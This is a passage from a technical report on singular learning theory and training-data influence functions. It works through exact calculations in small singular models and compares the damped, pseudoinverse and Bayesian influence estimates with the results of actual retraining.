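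Adding up the example losses gives L(g(u)) − L(w₀) = n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξₙ(u), so the posterior density in these coordinates is proportional to

exp(−n u^(2k) + √n u^k ξₙ(u)) · b(u) |u^h|.

As n grows, ξₙ approaches a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. On the set of minima, the process has mean 0 and has variance 2 when the model can represent the true distribution.

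In a regular model with one parameter and K = u², the posterior concentrates so close to the minimum that ξₙ is practically a single random number ξ. The exponent −nu² + √n·u·ξ then gives a Gaussian with mean ξ/(2√n) and variance 1/(2n). Changing the training set shifts this Gaussian without changing its shape.

A singular posterior differs from this in two ways. Its exponent can contain products such as u₁²u₂², which no Gaussian has. And the posterior can spread along the set of minima, so its shape depends on the values of ξₙ all along that set. Let t = n u^(2k), the expected total loss above the minimum, and let y be the position on the set of minima in the resolved coordinates. For large n, the density of t at a given y is proportional to

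t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ(y)).

Without the noise term, t has a gamma distribution with mean λ, which equals d/2 in a regular model.

In a two-parameter model whose minima form a curve, the noise ξ affects which parts of the curve get the most posterior weight. Let u be the coordinate across the curve, with K = u², and let y be the coordinate along it. Integrating the posterior over u gives each position y a weight proportional to exp(ξ(y)²/4), apart from the prior. Because ξ(y) has variance 2, a stretch of the curve where ξ is two standard deviations from zero gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of a stretch where it is zero. This ratio does not depend on n, so more data narrow the posterior across the curve but not along it. The favoured stretches change with a new training set of the same size.

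The weights differ only if some parts of the curve allow a better fit to the noise than others. For example, in the network a·tanh(bx), when the best function is zero, a small change in a from the line a = 0 adds a small multiple of tanh(bx). The shape of this function depends on b, so some values of b fit the noise in the labels better than others. Along the rescaling curve of a ReLU unit, by contrast, the same nearby functions can be reached from every point, so ξ(y)² does not vary.

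Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, plot the posterior of this two-parameter network for several sample sizes. They find it far from Gaussian at n = 5,000 even when the true a and b are both non-zero. For those true values the minima are isolated and regular, so the posterior should eventually form two Gaussian peaks. A nearby crossing can therefore distort the posterior at sample sizes where one might already trust the Gaussian limit. Murfet and colleagues tested the effect on predictions by applying the Laplace approximation to the last two layers of small networks, which had 18 parameters. The resulting error on new data was at least ten times that of the other approximations they tried, which included sampling from the posterior of the same layers.

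### What the classical formula misses along a curve

The curve of minima also shows how the classical formula can fail even when the Hessian is invertible. At each position y, the lowest training loss is −ξ(y)²/4 relative to L(w₀). Noise therefore makes the loss vary slightly along the otherwise flat curve, and the trained parameters ŵ sit at one of the low points. The Hessian of the summed loss is about 2n in the direction across the curve. Along the curve, the curvature comes only from the variation due to noise, which stays the same size as n grows.

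The trained parameters lie about 1/√n away from the curve, so each example's gradient along the valley is also of order 1/√n. In the classical formula, this direction contributes the product of two such gradients divided by a curvature of order 1. This term is of order 1/n, as large as the one from the direction across the valley. But the formula treats the posterior along the valley as a narrow Gaussian around ŵ, when the posterior actually follows exp(ξ(y)²/4) along the whole curve. More data do not correct this error because neither the bumps nor the posterior's width along the valley changes. Damping with γ much larger than the curvature of the bumps nearly removes the term, so the damped formula leaves out this part of the covariance.

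Bayesian influences in a singular model are typically of order 1/n, as in a regular model. This follows from Watanabe's convergence results, which show that n·Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) approaches the covariance of √t·a(xᵢ, y) and √t·a(xⱼ, y) under the limiting posterior distribution of t and y. The singularity changes the values of the influences, which depend on ξ and therefore on the whole training set.

### The sum of the self-influences

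An example's influence on its own loss, or self-influence, is BIF(i, i) = −Var(ℓᵢ), where the variance is over the posterior. Summing these variances over the training set gives V = Σᵢ Var(ℓᵢ), which Watanabe calls the functional variance. V is also the trace of Iba's matrix W.

The classical formula explains why V approaches d in a regular model that can represent the true distribution. With gᵢ for the gradient of example i at ŵ,

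V ≈ Σᵢ gᵢᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ = tr(H⁻¹ Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ).

For such a model, the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ approaches the Fisher matrix I, and so does H/n. The trace then approaches the trace of the d × d identity matrix, which is d. For the Gaussian mean, the sum is Σᵢ(yᵢ − θ)²/n, which approaches 1 when the data have variance 1, as the model assumes.

If the model is regular but wrong, the limit of the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, now denoted I, can differ from J, the limit of H/n, and V approaches tr(IJ⁻¹). For the Gaussian mean, V tends to 4 when the data have variance 4, although the model still has one parameter. A value of V far from d therefore does not prove that the model is singular.

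In a singular model V need not settle on a fixed number. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, states that V converges in distribution to a random variable, whose mean is 2ν for the ordinary posterior. The number ν is the singular fluctuation. It equals d/2 in a regular model that can represent the truth, and *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (2024) gives ½ tr(IJ⁻¹) for regular models in general. (Watanabe's 2010 paper omits the factor ½ in one place, but its other formulas require it.)

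The curve of minima shows how ν can differ from λ. The variance of an example's loss is the sum of the variance at a fixed position y on the curve and the variance caused by the spread along the curve. Summed over the examples, the first part is 1, which matches the classical formula if one inverts the Hessian only across the curve. The second part can't be negative, so in the limit V is at least 1 and ν is at least 1/2, the value of λ. ν equals λ if the example losses change in the same way across the curve at every position, as under exact rescaling. Otherwise, the classical formula restricted to the curved direction underestimates the total self-influence.

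No similarly simple geometric description of ν exists for singular models in general. *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) describes its geometrical meaning as still unknown, but its statistical meaning is clearer. If a Bayesian predicts by averaging the model's probabilities over the posterior, the expected loss minus the loss at w₀ is about λ/n on a new example and (λ − 2ν)/n on a training example. The gap is 2ν/n, so the expected total self-influence measures how much better the model fits its own training examples than new ones.

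In *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*, Plummer (2025) interprets ν physically as the posterior variance of the log-likelihood. For the whole dataset, this is the variance of the summed loss, which includes the covariances between examples, whereas V sums only the variances of single examples. In a regular, correct model, the variance of the summed loss is d/2, which equals ν. In a singular model that can represent the truth, Watanabe's formulas give the expected value of this variance as λ plus the rate at which ν changes with the inverse temperature (the power to which the likelihood is raised). This sum need not equal ν.

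### Deleting an example from a Bayesian model

Self-influence is a derivative, but for a Bayesian model it is possible to compare it with an actual deletion. Removing example i multiplies the posterior density by exp(ℓᵢ(w)) and renormalises it. The predictive loss on i is −log E[exp(−ℓᵢ)] before the deletion and log E[exp(ℓᵢ)] after it, where both averages are over the original posterior. Expanding the two logarithms and subtracting gives

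rise in loss = Var(ℓᵢ) + κ₄/12 + …,

where κ₄ is the fourth cumulant of ℓᵢ, which depends on how heavy the tails of its distribution are. The terms that involve skewness cancel. In the Gaussian sample with 100 observations and mean 0, deleting a point at 2 raises the predictive loss on that point by 0.040054, while Var(ℓᵢ) is 0.040050.

Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) is the average predictive loss on the training examples plus V/n, the average predicted rise. Leave-one-out cross-validation adds the average true rise instead. The 2010 paper proves that, for both singular and regular models, the two criteria differ only by an amount of order 1/n², whereas V/n is of order 1/n. *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) also writes the correction in WAIC as a sum of local influences, so more influential observations contribute more.

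The theorem implies that Bayesian self-influence predicts the average effect of deletion even in models whose Hessian has no inverse. It does not cover the effect of a deletion on other queries or guarantee that the examples are ranked correctly. It also assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as n grows, which is not true of the models with a separate rate for each site, where Giordano and Broderick found that linear extrapolation can fail.

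A second theorem in the same paper concerns the leave-one-out error and the error on new data, both measured relative to the loss at w₀. Up to smaller terms, the two errors add up to 2λ/n, and each averages λ/n. A training set that happens to give a below-average leave-one-out error therefore gives an above-average error on new data.

In a 2007 paper, Watanabe tested the predictions on linear networks with one hidden layer, six inputs and six outputs. The true map had rank 3, and each of the 25 training sets contained 500 examples. With six hidden units, the network has 72 parameters. A regular model with as many would have an error of 72/(2 · 500) = 0.072. Singular learning theory predicts 0.034, and the measured average was 0.0350. The WAIC estimate averaged 0.0314, about 10% too low, with a standard deviation of 0.0098 across training sets.

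### Where the theorems stop

Watanabe's proofs assume a bounded parameter set and example losses that are analytic in the parameters. Networks with tanh units can have analytic losses, but ReLU networks generally do not, because a ReLU has a kink at zero. The proofs also need either a model that can represent the truth or a further condition that bounds the variance of the excess losses near the minima. This condition can fail if a model is singular and cannot represent the truth, as is probably the case for a neural network trained on real data, and the errors may then behave differently. Watanabe wrote in 2010 that the values of λ and ν for such models were unknown even when the condition held.

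The results also describe a limit in which the number of examples grows while the number of parameters stays fixed. In the 2007 proof, the bound on the distance from the limiting posterior shrinks only like 1/log n, with an unspecified constant factor. With a million examples, 1/log n is still 0.07. Actual convergence can be faster, but the bound gives no guarantee for a network with more parameters than examples.

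Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, prove a result for finite n. They study distributions proportional to the prior times exp(−ω × total loss), where ω is a positive constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average expected loss under this distribution, above its minimum, is at most

C/n · [λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C₀],

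where C and C₀ do not depend on n. For ReLU networks they use an upper bound on λ from earlier work: half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. If that network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output, it has 61 parameters including biases, so λ is at most 30.5 however large the trained network is.

The bound is a limited guide to ordinary posteriors because it requires a small ω and its constant C₀ can be large. For regression with squared error, noise of variance 1 and predictions between −1 and 1, the bound's conditions put ω below 1/18, whereas the Bayesian posterior has ω = 1/2. In the paper's example of filling in a d₁ × d₂ matrix as a product of two matrices with inner dimension H, the estimate of C₀ is of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, which exceeds the number of parameters, H(d₁ + d₂). The bound also limits only the average loss,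 not the shape of the posterior or its covariances, so no comparable finite-sample result for influence follows from it.

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, not one that returns a single minimiser. The two have the same error to leading order in a regular model, but in a singular model the minimiser's error depends on the maximum of a Gaussian process over the set of minima and, according to Murfet and colleagues, is generally larger than λ/n. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as a central open question whether the geometry that governs Bayesian prediction also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

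## Exact calculations in small singular models

Singular learning theory describes large-sample limits, and its assumptions are hard to check in a neural network. In a model with one or two parameters, we can work out the classical influence, the effect of retraining and the posterior covariance, and compare them directly. Each of the two models below has a point where every example's gradient vanishes, and the classical formula fails differently at each. The calculations are original to this report, and most can be checked by hand.

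### A mean that is a square

Take n numbers y₁, …, yₙ from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and let the model set the mean to w². The true mean is 0, so w = 0 is the only correct parameter. Up to a constant, the loss on example i is

ℓᵢ(w) = ½(yᵢ − w²)²,

with gradient −2w(yᵢ − w²) and second derivative 6w² − 2yᵢ. The Fisher information of the whole sample is 4nw², which is zero at w = 0. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022), a review, has an example with information nq²θ^(2(q−1)), which is the same expression when q = 2.

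The training loss is

L(w) = ½Σyᵢ² − w²Σyᵢ + nw⁴/2,

and it is lowest where w² = max(0, ȳ), with ȳ the sample mean. What the classical formula gives depends on the sign of ȳ.

If ȳ is positive, the minima are at w = √ȳ and w = −√ȳ, and the curvature at each is 4nȳ. The classical influence is −(yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)/n, the same as for an ordinary Gaussian mean, and this is the correct derivative. If ȳ is negative, the only minimum is w = 0, where the curvature is 2n|ȳ| but every example's gradient is zero. The formula gives zero influence for every pair of examples, which is also correct, because a small change in the example weights leaves the weighted mean negative and the best w is still 0.

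When ȳ = 0, the curvature at w = 0 is also zero, so the undamped formula gives 0/0 and the damped formula gives zero for any γ. If we retrain with weight 1 + ε on example i, the weighted mean becomes εyᵢ/(n + ε), and w² equals this mean when it is positive and 0 when it is negative. The loss on a query j therefore changes at the rate −yᵢyⱼ/n on one side of ε = 0 and at the rate 0 on the other, so it has no derivative there unless yᵢ or yⱼ is zero.

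Let n = 100, with ȳ = 0, a training point yᵢ = 2 and a query yⱼ = 1. Adding a second copy of yᵢ raises the mean to 2/101, and the query loss falls from 0.5000 to 0.4804. Deleting yᵢ makes the mean negative, so w stays at 0 and the query loss does not change. The damped formula predicts no change in either case, which is correct only for the deletion. For a training point at −2, the same prediction is correct only for the copy, because deleting the point raises the mean above zero and lowers the query loss by 0.0200.

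*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) gives a strict local minimum as the condition for the classical derivation. The minimum at w = 0 is strict, so this condition is not enough without positive curvature.

With continuous data, ȳ is almost never exactly zero. Deleting a point at 2 moves the mean across zero with a probability of about 8% for n = 100 and under 1% for n = 10,000. Larger changes to the data cross the kink much more often. Removing a random half of a large dataset changes the sign of the mean a quarter of the time, because the sum over half the data has a correlation of √½ with the sum over all of it. A derivative at the original parameters cannot predict such a crossing, even when it is exact for infinitesimal changes.

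The expected loss above its minimum is K = w⁴/2, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1, compared with λ = 1/2 for a regular model with one parameter. The estimate of w also converges slowly. With 10,000 examples, ȳ is typically about 0.01 in size, so when ȳ is positive the fitted w is about 0.1. *Singularity structures and impacts on parameter estimation in finite mixtures of distributions* (Ho and Nguyen, 2016) describes a general pattern in which standard estimators no longer converge at the rate 1/√n where the Fisher information degenerates. The prediction w² still converges at the rate 1/√n in this model.

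### The posterior of the squared mean

Rescale the parameter to t = n^(1/4)w and write ξ = Σyᵢ/√n, which has a standard Gaussian distribution for every n. With a flat prior, the posterior density of t is proportional to

exp(ξt² − t⁴/2).

For ξ ≤ 0 this density has one peak, at t = 0. For ξ > 0 it has two, at t = √ξ and t = −√ξ. Half of all training sets therefore produce a posterior with two peaks, however large n is. These peaks can overlap substantially. At ξ = 1 the density midway between them is still 61% of its maximum, so a Gaussian fitted to one peak describes the posterior poorly. At ξ = 0 the single peak is flatter than a Gaussian and has thinner tails. Its kurtosis (the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance) is about 2.19, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

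The exponent 1/4 in the rescaling comes from the quartic term. Bras (2021), in *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum*, studies distributions proportional to exp(−f(x)/T) as the temperature T falls to zero, and finds a non-Gaussian rescaled limit along directions where f starts with a fourth-order term. Setting T = 1/n and f = w⁴/2 gives the posterior above with ξ = 0. In a learning problem, the function also depends on the data, and the noise adds a term ξt² that does not shrink relative to the quartic term as n grows. Written in terms of the excess loss t⁴/2, the density has the general form that Watanabe derived, with λ = 1/4.

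The BIF needs the posterior covariance of two losses. Apart from constants, ℓᵢ is −yᵢw² + w⁴/2, and w² = t²/√n, so the leading term is

BIF(i, j) ≈ −yᵢyⱼ · Var(t²)/n.

At ξ = 0, the average of t⁴ is 1/2 and the average of t² is 0.478, so Var(t²) = 0.5 − 0.2285 ≈ 0.27. The BIF is therefore about −0.27yᵢyⱼ/n, which lies between the two one-sided responses of the minimiser. With n = 100, yᵢ = 2 and yⱼ = 1, the leading term is −0.0054. The terms in w⁴ reduce its magnitude by 13%, to −0.0047. In the ordinary Gaussian mean model, the corresponding correction was 0.25%. The correction is larger here because it shrinks like 1/√n relative to the leading term, instead of 1/n.

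The table gives the influence for other values of ξ as a multiple of −yᵢyⱼ/n. The minimiser and posterior columns are correct to leading order in n, and the damped column uses n = 100 and γ = 10.

| ξ | Retrained minimiser | Damped formula | Posterior average (BIF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0 or 1, by direction | 0 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

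The posterior average responds smoothly where the minimiser's response jumps. Its response is non-zero for negative ξ because the posterior still gives some probability to non-zero w, and extra weight on an example changes that probability. The damped formula predicts a retrained minimiser better than the BIF does at ξ = −1 and ξ = 1. At ξ = 0, it misses the posterior's response entirely and the minimiser's response in one direction.

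The last column also gives the large-sample limit of the total self-influence V, which is Var(t²) because the squares yᵢ² average 1. Averaged over ξ, this limit is about 0.35, so the singular fluctuation ν is about 0.17, less than λ = 0.25. A singular model can therefore have ν below λ, whereas spread along a curve of minima can only raise ν above λ. The undamped classical formula would give a total self-influence of 1 for half of the training sets and 0 for the other half.

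Localising the posterior around w = 0, as Kreer and colleagues do for networks, adds the penalty (γ/2)w². In this model the penalty only replaces ξ with ξ − γ/(2√n). With n = 100, γ = 10 and ȳ = 0, the new value is −0.5 and the local BIF is about −0.18yᵢyⱼ/n. The leading term of its Gaussian expansion, the damped influence, is zero. The next term is ½ tr(H_φH⁻¹HᵢH⁻¹) with H + γI in place of H. It equals 2yᵢyⱼ/γ², which gives a BIF of −2yᵢyⱼ/n, about eleven times too large. With γ = 40, it gives −0.125yᵢyⱼ/n, and the correct value is −0.066yᵢyⱼ/n. Adding the next term therefore doesn't make the damped formula accurate unless the damping is strong enough to make the local posterior nearly Gaussian.

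### A product of two weights

A linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output has two weights, a and b, and models y as abx plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. Let S = Σxᵢ² and p = Σxᵢyᵢ/S, the best-fitting value of ab. Every pair (a, b) with ab = p minimises the training loss.

The residual of example i is rᵢ = yᵢ − pxᵢ. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient of the example's loss is −rᵢxᵢ(b, a), and the Hessian of the training loss is S times the outer product of (b, a) with itself. This Hessian has eigenvalue S(a² + b²) in the direction (b, a) and eigenvalue zero in the direction (a, −b), which is tangent to the set of minima.

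If p ≠ 0, the minima form a hyperbola with two smooth branches. The Hessian has no inverse anywhere on it, but it has a pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros as they are. The classical formula with the pseudoinverse gives

IF(i, j) = −rᵢrⱼxᵢxⱼ/S.

The weights a and b cancel, so the result is the same at every point of the hyperbola. It equals both the classical influence in an ordinary regression with the single parameter p and the correct derivative of the retrained query loss. The flat direction causes no error because moving along it changes no prediction.

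Damping multiplies this answer by S(a² + b²)/(S(a² + b²) + γ). For S = 1,000, γ = 10 and a = b = 1, the factor is 0.995. The factor is even closer to 1 at unbalanced points such as a = 10, b = 0.1, where the curvature is larger.

### Where the lines cross

If p = 0, the minima are the two lines a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. At a point (a, 0) other than the origin, the pseudoinverse formula still gives the correct answer, −yᵢyⱼxᵢxⱼ/S. Damping multiplies this by a²S/(a²S + γ). With S = 1,000 and γ = 10, the factor is 0.99 at a = 1, 0.50 at a = 0.1 and 0.01 at a = 0.01. At the origin, every gradient is zero, so both the damped and pseudoinverse formulas give 0. All these points give the same predictions, but the damped influence ranges from almost the correct value to zero.

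Retraining has no such dependence on the starting point if it always finds a minimum. Giving example i the weight 1 + ε moves the best product by about δ = εxᵢyᵢ/S, and the query loss changes at the rate −yᵢyⱼxᵢxⱼ/S. Unlike w², the product ab can take either sign, so the loss has no kink, but the parameters do not respond smoothly. The new minimum nearest the origin has |a| = |b| = √|δ|. With xᵢyᵢ = 2, S = 1,000 and one extra copy of example i (ε = 1), each parameter moves by about 0.045. Making ε a hundred times smaller reduces the movement only tenfold, to about 0.0045.

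The zero is correct when retraining means running gradient descent from exactly the origin, because the reweighted loss also has zero gradient there and the parameters stay put. If gradient descent starts from any nearby point off the lines, it can move away.

Noise usually prevents the product from being exactly zero. If the true product is 0 and S = 1,000, the fitted p is typically about 0.03 in size. The minima then form a hyperbola that comes within about 0.25 of the origin, and the damping factor at the nearest points is 0.86 for γ = 10. With inputs of size 1, S equals n, so γ = 10 equals the 0.01n that Koh and Liang used for a small convolutional network. If γ stays at 0.01n as n grows, the factor at the nearest points falls to 0.17 for a million examples, because the curvature there grows only like √n.

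*The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) restricts the learning coefficient λ and its multiplicity m to a small ball around a single minimum. For the loss x²y², whose minima are the lines x = 0 and y = 0, λ is 1/2 at every minimum, and only m distinguishes the crossing, where it is 2 instead of 1. This difference affects how quickly the area of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the loss tolerance is reduced. Suppose the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, so that the largest allowed |xy| falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Near a piece of a line away from the crossing, the area falls by a factor of 10. In the unit square with its corner at the crossing, it falls from 0.330 to 0.056, a factor of 5.9. The formula for products of matrices in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* gives the same values of λ and m when the matrices are single numbers.

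The network a·tanh(bx) has the same crossing when the true output is zero. Bhattacharya and colleagues give a change of variable for b that turns the network's expected loss into a product of two squares when the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The posterior of the product model barely depends on which minimum training found, unless a localising prior keeps it near one. With standard Gaussian priors on a and b and p = 0, the BIF is, to leading order, the pseudoinverse answer multiplied by S·Var(ab), which is about 0.76 for S = 1,000 and 0.87 for S = 1,000,000. The factor is below 1 because the prior density of the product ab is infinite at zero, which pulls the product towards zero. The shortfall shrinks only about as fast as 2/log S. The pseudoinverse formula is therefore a moderately good approximation to the posterior covariance on the lines, where it also gives the exact response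 of the minimiser, but it matches neither at the crossing.

### Flat directions and drops in rank

The hyperbola and the crossing differ because of the rank of the derivative of the map from parameters to predictions, which is the number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the predictions. In the product model, this rank is 0 at the origin and 1 everywhere else. In the squared-mean model, it is 0 at w = 0 and 1 everywhere else. For both models, the Hessian of the expected loss at a correct parameter has the same rank as this derivative.

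Where the rank is constant throughout a neighbourhood, we can choose coordinates so that the predictions depend on only some of them. The example losses don't depend on the other coordinates either, so those coordinates contribute nothing to any influence. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) uses this argument to prove that if the rank has its largest value k at every parameter that gives the true distribution, then λ = k/2 and m = 1.

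*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports such counts for a small network with 18 parameters (12 weights and 6 biases) that compresses six inputs into two hidden units and reconstructs them. At a solution where the weight vectors of the six inputs form a hexagon, λ is 8.5, half of 17. The other direction in parameter space rotates the whole hexagon, which doesn't change the output. At a pentagon solution, three more parameters are free, two weights and a bias, and λ is 7.

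Even if the rank is constant along the set of minima, the pseudoinverse formula can give different influences at different minima when the rank is higher just beside the set. The network a·tanh(bx) is an example. On the line a = 0, the output is zero for every b, and the rank is 1 except at b = 0. Just off the line, the rank is generally 2, because changing b then also changes the output. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, half with x = 1 and half with x = 3, and the observed outputs add up to zero within each half. Then every point on the line a = 0 is a minimum. For two examples with x = 3 and y = 1, the formula gives an influence of −0.0018 when b is close to zero and −0.0010 when b is large, even though the predictions are identical. In the product model, the influences are the same at every point on the lines other than the origin, because each of these points allows the same small changes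 to the predictions.

Neither the number of flat directions nor λ by itself distinguishes these cases. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* gives a small example, based on the practice of fine-tuning a network by adding a product BA of two small matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Here BA is a 2 × 2 matrix of rank one, built from four parameters, with a true upper-left entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The paper compares what happens when the data reveal only some of the entries:

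| Entries that the data reveal | Curved directions | λ | m | Singularity left after removing the curved directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 3 | 3/2 | 1 | none |
| All but the upper right | 2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Only the two on the diagonal | 1 | 1 | 2 | two lines crossing |

The last two rows have the same λ. With one hidden entry, the two flat directions are idle and cause no error. With only the diagonal visible, the lower-right entry is a product of two parameters that are both zero at the true solution, as in the model y = abx. An example whose loss depends only on that entry has zero gradient there, so the damped formula assigns it zero influence, although refitting to the reweighted data would change the entry.

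The paper also gives a general result that separates the two kinds of flatness. Near any correct parameter, suitable coordinates turn the expected loss, up to constant factors, into a sum of squares plus a remainder that depends only on the other coordinates and has no quadratic part. If there are s squares, λ is s/2 plus the learning coefficient of the remainder. When the remainder is identically zero, all the other coordinates are idle. Otherwise the loss depends on them through terms that the Hessian at that point does not contain.

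### A linear model with redundant parameters

*Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (Rao, 2026) studies only the harmless kind of flatness. Its example is a regression with d parameters θ whose predictions depend on θ only through a known matrix B of rank r. The remaining d − r directions of θ change no prediction. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the evidence (the probability of the data averaged over the prior) has an exact formula. The learning coefficient is r/2.

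Rao compares the exact log evidence with the large-sample form of the Laplace approximation. Its penalty is (d/2) log n instead of λ log n, so the approximation should fall below the exact value by an amount that grows like (d/2 − λ) log n = ((d − r)/2) log n.

The experiment uses d = 6 and generates data for each rank from 1 to 6, with sample sizes of 50, 100, 200, 400 and upwards and several random seeds. Rao fits a straight line to the error of the approximation (the approximate log evidence minus the exact one) against log n. The table gives the slopes from one representative configuration alongside those the formula predicts.

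| Rank r | Predicted slope, −(d − r)/2 | Slope with the penalty (d/2) log n | Slope with the penalty λ log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −2.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −1.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.49 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.98 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The measured slopes match the prediction to within 0.07. Rao's formal statement of the result has the opposite sign, but subtracting the two expansions it uses gives the negative slope found in the experiment. Such fits can be noisy. In a separate comparison of one regular and one singular model, the regular model's slope should have been zero but was 0.20 with either penalty. The singular model's slope was −0.99 with the penalty (d/2) log n and 0.01 with the correct one.

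Rao also describes one three-dimensional subspace in two ways, with three vectors and with six. The exact log evidences are nearly equal, at −297.53 and −297.76. The approximation that counts parameters gives −293.80 and −301.75, so it penalises the redundant description by about 8 units. Using λ log n as the penalty gives −293.80 for both, which is still about 4 units from the exact values because the formula leaves out terms that don't grow with n.

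The paper proposes estimating λ from data as minus half the slope of the log evidence against log n. The factor of one half is a mistake, because the paper's own expansion gives a slope of −λ once the best log-likelihood has been subtracted. Even with this corrected, the method has been tested only in models where λ was already known.

The experiment provides only narrow evidence about influence functions. The error comes from counting all d parameters in the penalty, not from the shape of the posterior, which is exactly Gaussian in this regression. A Laplace approximation that includes the prior's curvature in the Hessian would give the exact marginal likelihood and the exact posterior covariance of the parameters, with the prior's curvature acting as damping. The rank of B is also the same at every θ, so the redundant directions contribute nothing to the influence.

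## Theorems that support damped and pseudoinverse influence functions

Several theorems support using Hessian-based influence functions in neural networks. Each replaces the retrained minimiser, which may have no derivative at a singular point, with something else: a network held close to its current outputs, a derivative taken through the training run, or a posterior restricted to a neighbourhood of the trained parameters. All of them give the damped or pseudoinverse formula, under assumptions that can be tested on the small singular models above.

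### The training problem behind the damped formula

Practical influence estimates use damping, often at parameters where training stopped early. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, construct a training problem for which such an estimate is correct. Write fₖ(w) for the network's output on training example k, and cₖ(y) for the loss of an output y on that example, so that ℓₖ(w) = cₖ(fₖ(w)). The loss must be convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The Bregman divergence

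Dₖ(y, ŷ) = cₖ(y) − cₖ(ŷ) − ∇cₖ(ŷ)ᵀ(y − ŷ)

measures how far an output y is from the trained network's output ŷ = fₖ(ŵ). It is zero at y = ŷ and never negative. For the squared error ½(y − t)² it equals ½(y − ŷ)², whatever the label t. In effect, the network's own output replaces the label.

The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters w that minimise

Σₖ Dₖ(fₖ(w), fₖ(ŵ)) + ε ℓᵢ(w) + (γ/2)‖w − ŵ‖²,

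where ε is the change in the weight of example i, and ε = −1 stands for its deletion. The first term keeps the outputs on the training data close to what they were, and the last keeps the parameters close to ŵ. When ε = 0, the minimiser is ŵ itself, even if training had not converged. (Bae and colleagues average the losses and write λ for the damping, so γ = nλ.)

To linearise the problem, write Δ = w − ŵ, and let Jₖ be the matrix of first derivatives of fₖ at ŵ. Replace fₖ(w) with fₖ(ŵ) + JₖΔ, replace cₖ with its second-order expansion, and replace ℓᵢ with its first-order expansion. Up to a constant, the objective becomes

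½ΔᵀGΔ + ε∇ℓᵢᵀΔ + (γ/2)‖Δ‖², with G = Σₖ JₖᵀCₖJₖ,

where Cₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of cₖ at the trained output. Setting the gradient to zero gives Δ = −ε(G + γI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. The query loss therefore changes at the rate

−∇ℓⱼᵀ(G + γI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ,

which is the damped influence formula with G in place of H. (The expansion of the loss printed in the paper lacks a factor of ½ that this result needs.)

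The Gauss–Newton Hessian G leaves out the part of H that comes from the second derivatives of the network's outputs, which can have either sign. Because the loss is convex in the outputs, G has no negative eigenvalues, so G + γI is invertible for every γ > 0. The result doesn't require an isolated minimum or a stationary point.

For a smooth network, the formula is also the exact derivative of the full PBRF at ε = 0. The gradient of Dₖ with respect to the output is zero at ŷ, so the terms containing second derivatives of fₖ vanish and the Hessian of the first term is exactly G. Linearisation therefore causes an error only when ε is nonzero.

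The Gaussian mean shows why the PBRF is useful when training has not converged. If training on 100 observations with mean 0 stopped at θ = 0.5, deleting a point at 2 and continuing to convergence moves θ to −0.02. Almost all of this movement comes from the extra training. The PBRF without a proximity penalty moves θ by −0.0152, and the formula predicts −0.0150.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks are "giving accurate answers to a different question". They argue that uses such as finding mislabelled examples do not require an exact prediction of what retraining would produce. Grosse and colleagues also treat the PBRF as the quantity their language-model influences approximate, and they compute those influences with EK-FAC, which approximates the inverse of G one layer at a time.

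This result is partly circular as support for the formula, because Bae and colleagues designed the PBRF so that the formula would be its derivative. Its relevance to retraining depends on how closely the PBRF matches a retrained network. Retraining from scratch starts from different parameters, has no proximity penalty and fits the original labels. The starting point matters because the loss has flat directions. When the loss is quadratic, gradient descent ends at the minimum nearest to where it began, so a new start usually leads to a different minimum.

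### The PBRF at a singular point

The model that sets a Gaussian mean to w² shows what this construction does at a singularity. Let the sample mean be 0, so that training ends at w = 0 and every gradient vanishes. With u = w², the PBRF minimises

½(n + ε)u² + (γ/2 − εyᵢ)u

over u ≥ 0, which gives u = max(0, (εyᵢ − γ/2)/(n + ε)). The parameters stay at zero until εyᵢ exceeds γ/2. The damped formula, which gives zero influence, is therefore exactly right for a range of weight changes, and a larger γ widens that range.

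Suppose we duplicate a point at 2 in a dataset of 100 observations. If γ is at least 4, the PBRF does not change. If γ = 1, u rises to 0.0149 and the loss on a query at 1 falls by 0.0147. Ordinary retraining lowers that loss by 0.0196. The formula predicts no change in all three cases. Strong damping makes the formula accurate for the PBRF, but it also stops the PBRF from responding to an example that affects ordinary retraining.

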